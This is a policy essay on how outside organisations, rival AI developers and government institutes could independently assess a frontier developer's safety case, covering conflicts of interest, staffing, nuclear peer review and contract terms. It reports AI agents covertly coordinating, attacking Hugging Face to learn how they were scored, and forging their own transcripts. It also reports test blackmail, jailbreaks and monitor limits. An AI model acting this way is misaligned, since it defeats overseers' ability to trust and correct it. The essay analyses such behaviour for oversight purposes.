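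Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for studying how models behave. ITPro reports that it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. According to Mother Jones, Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce could tell the hypothetical developer whether its tests for claim (c) were adequate. Judging the whole argument for that claim is a different skill, so the developer should ask Transluce for examples of such work.

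### Commercial firms

Apollo Research specialises in covert behaviour by models. It was a nonprofit until 2026, when it began converting to a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose but can take investors and make a profit. It said demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It has raised venture capital and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. It also opened an office in Washington and planned more hiring for late 2026 (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

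Apollo Research charges market rates to the companies it evaluates and has rules to limit the resulting conflict of interest. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in such a company must stay out of its evaluation. These rules are stricter than most of the legal definitions of independence in Europe and America.

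But Apollo published these rules two months before it announced the product business, and they don't mention customers. If the hypothetical developer bought Apollo's monitoring software and cited it as evidence for claim (c), Apollo would be judging its own product. The rules also don't cover investors in Apollo who own shares in a developer. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission before other considerations. That may help, but the other two directors can outvote this one.

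Apollo Research has at least shown that it can withhold an opinion, which makes it more useful than an assessor that always reaches a conclusion. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its work for developers, records in its February 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its researchers will monitor training runs at OpenAI and help correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. thezvi writes that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Someone who helped correct a model in training should not then judge whether the training went well. The same article cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a firm that its client might one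 day buy has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with that client.

Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, will test Anthropic's safeguards and its models' behaviour, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Accenture is so large that losing the fee would barely affect it, but it has more at stake in its partnership with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If Faculty concluded that a Claude model was too dangerous to use, it would hurt a product that its parent company helps to sell. If Faculty assessed another developer, it would have the opposite conflict, because it would be judging a competitor of its parent's partner.

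Vals AI is a startup that measures how well models perform tasks from particular industries. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It could check whether the hypothetical developer ran and scored its automated tests properly, but its experience with industry tasks is weak evidence that it could judge any of the three main claims.

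### Government AI institutes

Government institutes do not need developers' money. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. By 2024 the institute described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Its work covered biological misuse, safeguards and autonomous systems, so it has some expertise on all three claims. It can also use secret intelligence about who might attempt an attack, which no private evaluator can.

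The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has shown similar skill. In 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's specialists first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that makes an AI agent follow somebody else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time.

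OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes that episode, calls the agreements with both institutes voluntary. The weakness of voluntary access became clear in April 2026, when specialists at UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version. Because access was voluntary, the institute could not insist on a proper test, although its specialists had the skill to carry one out.

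The institutes also recruit from the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute to lead its research. Institutes need people like him, but a developer or a regulator should ask them, as they should ask anyone else, when they left, whether they still own shares, and whether they expect to go back.

Government institutes also answer to ministers, who have their own reasons to want a particular result. A government may be courting a developer's investment or buying its models. The British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, and the American one, now called CAISI, dropped "Safety" later that year. These changes are weak evidence about the quality of the institutes' tests, but they do show that governments set the priorities. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, under a president who has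 praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". An official there who found a serious fault in a leading American model might need a lot of courage to publish it.

### Universities, safety firms and former employees

Universities have many of the specialists that AI evaluators lack, such as laboratory biologists, statisticians and people who know how to run surveys. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) already lists work by subject experts as one of three kinds of outside testing. A professor with a permanent post can annoy a developer with little risk to their job, but their laboratory may be less secure if it runs on donated computing or its students hope for jobs at the same company. Few academics can leave their teaching for four months, so universities are better suited to short, defined jobs. For claim (a), a biologist and a statistician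 could review the design of the uplift study in a week or two.

Established safety assessment firms, such as those that assess railways and chemical plants, could supply the safety engineers. Some are already accredited for other industries. The firms also earn most of their income outside AI, so losing one AI client would hardly affect them. But they would have to hire people with experience of getting a model to show its full abilities.

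Former employees of developers know which records a company keeps and which awkward results rarely reach a final report. But those who left after a dispute may be too hard on their old employer, and those who left on good terms with valuable shares may be too kind. OpenAI had such a dispute in October 2026, when it dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

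A former employee of an AI developer is a sensible candidate if they left some time ago, have sold their shares in the company and never worked on the systems under review. The developer should ask whether an agreement with the former employer restricts what the candidate may say. Staff who still work for a rival developer have fresher knowledge but different conflicts of interest.

### Three reviewers, six days

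An incident in July 2026 shows how much a small outside team can do. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents at once in ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

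OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the period they looked at. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the reviewers had seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

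The team consisted of two METR employees and one from Redwood. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's systems for themselves.

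On the first two visits, the reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and wrote as it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, it supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to roughly 1,300. The reviewers then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check, and the reviewers could not have done it if OpenAI had refused the third visit.

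Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long. Even if the average were one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript, or about 36 years of full-time work for all of them.

The reviewers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted were often unreliable. The agents produced over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deceptive request to change some Hugging Face code without making clear that the request was malicious. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that such output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

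Independence was also a problem because the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model used by about 5% of the attacking agents. The reviewers saw no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule it out. Some of the attacking agents had also learned to fake parts of their own transcripts. The reviewers found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and said that a good enough forgery might have left no trace.

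Assessors could make such an analysis more independent by running a second company's model on a sample of the same transcripts. Using an open model on the developer's own machines would avoid sending secrets to a competitor. Assessors could also plant known misbehaviour in some transcripts and count how often the analysis agents miss it. Neither method would remove the difficulty, but the second would measure it.

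METR's reviewers disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. To their credit, they disclosed this, and it shows that the need for future access can influence how even a well-funded nonprofit that took no fee writes its review.

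The inquiry is still encouraging in that three people published a detailed account of an extremely complicated event four weeks after agreeing to investigate. But they had a cooperative developer and were answering questions about something that had already happened. An assessor judging claim (c) has to decide whether something is absent from months of ordinary use, which would probably mean searching more records with fewer clues about where to look.

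### How many assessors the work would take

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI gives a rough unit for estimating demand. It uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months, and covers only the subject of claim (c).

The numbers of developers and assessments have to be assumed. Four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such exercises in 2026, so two assessments a year seems a reasonable minimum. At that rate, claim (c) alone would take 4 × 2 × 24 = 192 person-months a year. Claims (a) and (b) might take more or less work, but if each needed a team of the same size, the total for all three claims would be 576 person-months a year.

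| Assumptions | Person-months a year | People, if they do nothing else | People, if assessments take two-thirds of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, two assessments each, claim (c) only | 192 | 16 | 24 |
| Four developers, two assessments each, all three claims | 576 | 48 | 72 |
| Six developers, four assessments each, all three claims | 1,728 | 144 | 216 |

The last column is more realistic, since assessors also have to train, recruit and develop new tests. In that column, the middle row would need 72 specialists, and METR has fewer than 50 employees in total. The last row allows for xAI, a Chinese developer and more frequent assessments. None of the rows includes a second team to check the first team's work.

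Two assessments a year also wouldn't be enough to fully assess every model. Apollo's list shows that it examined GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex eight weeks later, so a four-month assessment of the older model would have finished long after the newer one came out. METR has chosen to assess each company as a whole at intervals, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). That is more manageable, but the hypothetical developer would still need someone to check that its new model doesn't differ importantly from the last one.

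Six people may be too few even for one developer, which would make every figure in the table too low. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with decades of practice behind them.

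Computing could cost more than salaries. The Hugging Face reviewers used about $22,000 worth of computing per person for each day on site. At that rate, a team of six working 80 days each would use over $10 million, and eight such assessments would use about $85 million, more than METR raised in its best six months. An ordinary assessment would probably be less intensive than an emergency investigation, but the potential expense helps explain why even a rich nonprofit accepts free computing credits.

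### Matching candidates to roles

No candidate could judge the hypothetical safety case alone. A workable team might have METR or Apollo assess claim (c), SecureBio assess claim (a), a safety assessment firm review the list of hazards, and a government institute test the safeguards for claim (b). One of the private organisations would have to lead the team and take responsibility for the combined opinion. Apollo should take part only if it has not sold the developer its monitoring software.

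The table compares each candidate with the railway, nuclear and aviation roles. The designee column assumes that a public authority exists and has findings to delegate.

| Candidate | Rail-style assessor | Nuclear-style peer | Aviation-style designee | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Could lead a team | Yes, for claim (c), unless it advised on the work | Possible | Biologists, spare staff, a right of access |
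| Apollo Research | Could lead on claim (c) | Yes, for claim (c) | Possible, if it sells the developer nothing else | Breadth; rules about product customers |
| Transluce | Not alone | Yes, for the tests behind claim (c) | Possible, for narrow findings | A record of judging whole safety cases |
| SecureBio | Only as part of a team | Yes, for claim (a) | Possible, for biological tests | Hazard analysis; wider access |
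| Faculty | Possible, for developers with no ties to Accenture | Possible, with the same limit | Possible, with the same limit | Distance from Anthropic's business |
| Goodfire | No, where it helped with training | Possible, for models it has not worked on | Possible, for narrow findings about a model's internals | Separation between helping and judging |
| Vals AI | No | Only for automated tests | Possible, for checking test scores | Experience of catastrophic risks |
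| Government AI institutes | Possible, but reluctant to certify safety | Yes, for all three claims | No; they could appoint and supervise designees | Legal power to see models; distance from ministers |
| Universities | Rarely | Yes, for single questions | Possible, for individual academics | Time, and often their own computing |
| Safety assessment firms | Could lead, with hired AI specialists | Yes, for hazards and the structure of the argument | Possible, for checks of process | Skill in drawing out a model's abilities |
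| Former developer staff | Only within an organisation | Yes, after a suitable gap | Good fit, as consultants | An organisation behind them; sometimes freedom to speak |

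## Exchanging reviewers between competing developers

Many of the people best able to judge the hypothetical developer's safety case work for its competitors. They have trained frontier models, seen them misbehave and learned how a weak test can look like a strong one. But their employers would gain if the developer's model were delayed. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of exchange.

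### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results on 27 August 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models without exchanging staff. They used the API, the software interface that outside programmers pay to use, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that the results therefore describe the models themselves, not products such as ChatGPT, which can have further safeguards. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, but OpenAI could read at least some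 of Claude's reasoning, since its report quotes it.

| What the companies tested | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated, even on planning terrorist attacks; o3 was more cautious |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| Refusing requests that carry little risk | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
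| Answering factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made up more |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Scheming, such as lying about unfinished work | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults and had to change them for o3 and o4-mini. Its main testing software was also built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's scheming tests were slanted the other way, because OpenAI and Apollo Research had developed most of them against OpenAI's own smaller models.

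Grading also caused problems. OpenAI (2025) tried about 20 variations on each of 60 forbidden questions, and its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the answers, they decided that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark a tactful refusal as a failure. A developer can therefore test a rival's models unfairly without intending to, because it has spent years fitting its tools to its own models.

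The sample sizes are also too small to rule out low rates of scheming. OpenAI ran each of its 13 scheming scenarios 100 times per model. If a model never schemes in 100 runs of a scenario, its true rate there could still be about 3%.

The companies disagreed about how much work an exchange takes. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as those in which a model might report its own operator to the press. Bowman and colleagues expect such close coordination to stay a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise in models that the tester doesn't know well. They would rather publish test materials for everyone to use, though a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

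The exercise produced evidence about models, but neither company judged the other's safety case. The models had also been in public use for some time, which gave Anthropic some assurance that no major surprises remained, whereas the hypothetical model has not been in public use.

### Attempts to go further

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to have published a second exchange, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they came close to agreeing on one. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that, under the draft, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep data from the tests.

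Accounts of what happened next differ. Rai described the talks as continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relied on another outlet's summary and wrote that the companies had dropped the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. The Information's headline fits Ehsan's account better. Even if the companies had signed the deal, it would not have covered a model like the hypothetical one, which is not on sale.

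Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, proposed a wider scheme in July 2026, in which rival developers would review models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that by September his list of participants included xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies. He admitted that xAI's rivals had not agreed.

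Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) explains that Musk's competitors would get early API access and could warn the public about any fault the developer had not fixed. The tests would come before release, which would be an important improvement on the 2025 exercise. They would still not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without judging each other's models, and none of the four organisations that ITPro lists as OpenAI's first embedded evaluators is a rival developer.

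### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Nuclear operators have exchanged reviewers for more than 40 years. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Nine months later, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and people on loan from other operators' plants. They watch crews at work and read documents, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

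After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Its teams include staff from plants in other countries.

Operators had good reasons to be frank with these visitors. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under American law, if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance, every reactor owner must also help pay the excess, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the operators "hostages of each other". When INPO began, most of them also sold electricity in separate territories, so a reviewer's employer rarely gained customers when the reviewed plant had problems.

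INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The operators' jointly owned insurer considers INPO's plant grades when setting premiums. INPO's president also presents the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting, so an executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face peers who might have to help pay for an accident there.

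Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the management of the company that ran the plant, and the company's president and chairman soon left. INPO probably had much more influence after the shutdown.

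These reviews can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO's reviews looked mainly at how staff ran a plant and not at its design, so reviewers had little reason to check whether a seawall was high enough. WANO later widened its reviews and shortened the usual interval between them from six years to four.

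Few of the conditions that made operators candid hold among AI developers.

| What helped nuclear operators | Whether AI developers have it |
|---|---|
| Harm to one is harm to all | Partly. A disaster could bring strict rules for everyone, but customers can also move to a rival |
| Confidential reports | Possible by contract, though a court could order a company to produce a rival's warning |
| Shared insurance | No. Developers have no joint insurer that sets premiums by a reviewer's grades |
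| Pressure from other chief executives | Weak. There are only a few, and they compete for the same customers and staff |
| A regulator that can shut the plant | Not in the United States or Britain, where frontier models need no licence |

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that competing developers share only some of the consequences of one company's failure. ITPro reports that the attack led to a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour, so it did affect other companies. But when California then sued OpenAI, the company's competitors did not have to share the costs.

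### Secrets and competition law

A tester from a rival company learns where a model is weak, and possibly how to copy its strengths. Ehsan points to distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Large-scale testing produces the kind of answers that distillation needs. The draft deal's promise not to keep test data would help, but a developer would have trouble checking that its rival had honored it. OpenAI and Anthropic also had some reason for distrust. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service before the two companies published the 2025 results.

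The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers fear independent evaluators embedded at their companies could carry secrets to rivals. Developers have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A developer with this fear is unlikely to show its training methods to a competitor's researcher, who would remember any good ideas even after deleting the files. Yet a reviewer may need information that the developer regards as secret to judge the risk.

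Competition law is a more manageable obstacle. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Running safety tests on a rival's model and reporting the results would probably not break either. The legal risk comes from other things competitors might discuss or agree to. If reviewers tell their employer when a rival plans to release a model, the employer could adjust its own launch or prices. If two developers promise not to release anything without each other's approval, each gets a veto over the other's products.

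Ehsan warns that two dominant developers that certify each other could make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market while doing little to improve safety. Developers can reduce the legal risk by exchanging only technical findings and each deciding alone what to do about them. In the United States, they can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement.

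### Too kind, too harsh or too similar

Two companies that review each other both have a reason to be lenient, even if they never agree to be. A reviewer who writes a damning report knows that the other company's staff will soon examine a model from the reviewer's own employer.

A rival's report of no serious fault is much less informative if the rival is lenient. Suppose the assessor of the hypothetical safety case thinks there is an 80% chance that claim (b), that safeguards stop misuse, is true. A rival tests the safeguards and reports no serious fault. If the claim is true, an honest or lenient rival would report this 90% of the time. If the claim is false, an honest rival would still miss the fault 30% of the time, so its report should raise the assessor's confidence to about 92%. A lenient rival might report no fault 80% of the time even when the claim is false, so its report should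 raise confidence only to about 82%, a gain that hardly justifies the effort of the review.

A rival may also be too harsh. Under Musk's scheme, a public warning a few days before a launch could cost the developer a lot of business, even if the warning was wrong. Ehsan reports that Musk also said a developer that ignored a warning would face "enormous" liability. That liability would make companies take warnings seriously, but it would also give their lawyers a strong reason to keep rivals from testing the model at all.

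Reviewers from competing developers may share the developer's assumptions and so overlook a flaw that all the companies have. A reviewer might also hesitate to call a practice unsafe if their own employer does the same thing. In the case of Fukushima, reviewers from dozens of plants didn't help with a question that was outside the scope of their reviews. A team of reviewers from competitors therefore also needs people from outside the industry, such as the safety engineers who might help to list the hazards.

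### When a rival's opinion would add weight

A fault that others can reproduce counts as evidence whatever the motives of the rival who found it. If a competitor's researcher finds a prompt that gets past the developer's safeguards, a neutral evaluator can test the same prompt. A statement that the researcher found nothing is weaker evidence, because the researcher might have found a fault and not reported it. Developers should therefore use rivals mainly to look for faults, and leave the opinion on the safety case to an independent assessor.

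For the hypothetical model, rivals would be most useful on claim (b). They employ people who break safeguards for a living and can test them without knowing how the developer trained the model. But the developer would have to leave its filters on. In 2025 both companies relaxed theirs, which made sense for studying the models, but those tests show little about how well complete safeguards stop misuse.

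For claim (c), that the model does not covertly work against its developer, a rival could contribute tests that the model has never seen. If the model sabotaged its work in one of them, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding no sabotage would support the claim only modestly unless the reviewer could also read the model's reasoning and training records. A developer would be least willing to show those to a competitor, so the neutral assessor should examine them.

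Rivals have less to add on claim (a), about biological weapons. They could help draw out the model's full abilities, but specialist evaluators and government institutes already have biologists, and it would be unwise to share dangerous biological details with more companies than necessary.

Some conditions would make the rivals' work more credible:

- **A neutral organisation runs the review.** It chooses the people on loan from rival developers, as INPO does with operators' staff, and repeats every test that reveals a fault before anyone announces it.
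- **The reviewers' tests include planted faults.** The neutral organisation weakens a copy of the safeguards without telling the reviewers how. A team that reports nothing is either careless or too lenient.
- **Reviewers stay away from competing work.** They use the developer's computers, take no model outputs home, and spend an agreed period afterwards away from their employer's similar projects.
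- **No two companies review each other in the same year.** This makes it harder to trade a kind report for another.

The last condition, that no two companies review each other, requires at least five developers if each review team includes people from two rivals. With four developers, there would be eight reviewing relationships a year but only six pairs of companies, so at least two pairs would be reviewing each other. Five developers would be just enough, with ten relationships and ten pairs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI could therefore run such a scheme, but only if all five took part. If one refused, the others would have to use one rival per team or accept some direct swaps and disclose them in the safety case.

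## Agreeing access, payment and publication

An outside assessor can only be as independent as its contract allows. Suppose the hypothetical developer finds a well-qualified nonprofit to judge claim (c), that the model does not covertly work against its developer. If the developer decides which records the nonprofit reads, which employees it meets and what it publishes, the developer still controls most of the result.

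*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists seven things to settle before an evaluator starts work inside a developer: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to negotiate these in autumn 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares three of these agreements.

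| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about covert behaviour, over four months | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff have | Code, data, training results and intermediate versions, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models and their full written reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents |
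| What the developer may hold back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property | Any further access that Transluce requests |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
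| Payment | None; METR accepts free model access | Apollo normally charges market rates | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories | Own conclusions; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence | Own conclusions; possible redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| If they disagree | METR may criticise redactions publicly | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

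METR has the best terms Anthropic offers. According to Reuters, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic describes all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage.

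### Who sets the questions

OpenAI has agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi, METR may set its own priorities and decide what to search for within that run. METR will see intermediate versions of the model, samples of the model's work and records of what the monitoring caught. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring.

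Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the work will be less extensive than METR proposed. A narrow scope is reasonable for a pilot, and choosing the largest run leaves OpenAI little room to pick an unusually clean one. But METR's findings will apply only to that run, and a reader who hears that "METR assessed OpenAI" could easily assume they cover more.

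A narrow scope would be a problem in the hypothetical safety case because its claims depend on one another. An assessor who could open only the files on covert behaviour would miss any sign of it in the biology results. The contract should let the assessor follow a question into other parts of the safety case and require the developer to give written reasons for any refusal.

The length of an assessment also limits what evaluators can do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. Continuous assessment suits a model that the developer keeps changing, but evaluators will get to know the developer's staff better and may become reluctant to criticise them. The hypothetical developer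 could reduce that risk by keeping the same organisation for several years and rotating its evaluators every year.

### What "employee-like access" means

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI has not kept that promise. In an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale asked readers to imagine an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues and cannot use the company's internal messaging. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

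Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the company's approach by writing that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that are most important for testing key safety claims. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord calls only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can fairly say it is meeting that commitment. Thezvi notices that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and seems right to conclude that the pilots are welcome but fall short of it.

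"Employee-like" access is too vague for a contract, since a company's recruiters and its researchers can see very different things. METR's October proposal has a better test, under which evaluators would get access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would normally have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. The developer would have to compare the evaluator's access with that of a real job, and an outsider could check the comparison by asking what someone in that job can open.

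Anthropic's agreement with METR nearly meets this test but excludes the model's architecture, the design of its network. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter to an assessment, subject to internal approval.

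They could matter a great deal for claim (c). The hypothetical developer argues that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to work against it. That argument is fairly strong if the model has to write out its longer reasoning as text, but much weaker if a new design lets the model do more of that reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. An assessor who knew nothing about the design might accept the argument in either case. The contract should therefore at least require the developer to tell the assessor about any design change that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

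A contract can't list every document an assessor will want, so it also needs a rule for handling refused requests. Transluce may ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The hypothetical developer could easily adopt this rule. A list of refusals would also help readers tell a minor gap in access from a serious one, which a general statement about "limited access" would not.

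### Talking to staff

OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage engineers with worries that management does not share, who are the people an assessor most needs to hear from.

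Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR proposes that developers also allow private interviews. Privacy matters even when every employee is on the approved list, because an engineer will describe a failed safeguard more frankly if a manager isn't listening.

Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs. If those logs fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI may decline, but Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the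 conclusions.

Such a rule makes sense because one engineer may misremember, and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But it lets the developer decide whether a damaging statement counts as confirmed. A better clause would give the developer ten working days to confirm, correct or deny the statement in writing. The assessor could also let an unconfirmed statement affect its opinion, even if it had to keep the details private.

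### The October dismissals

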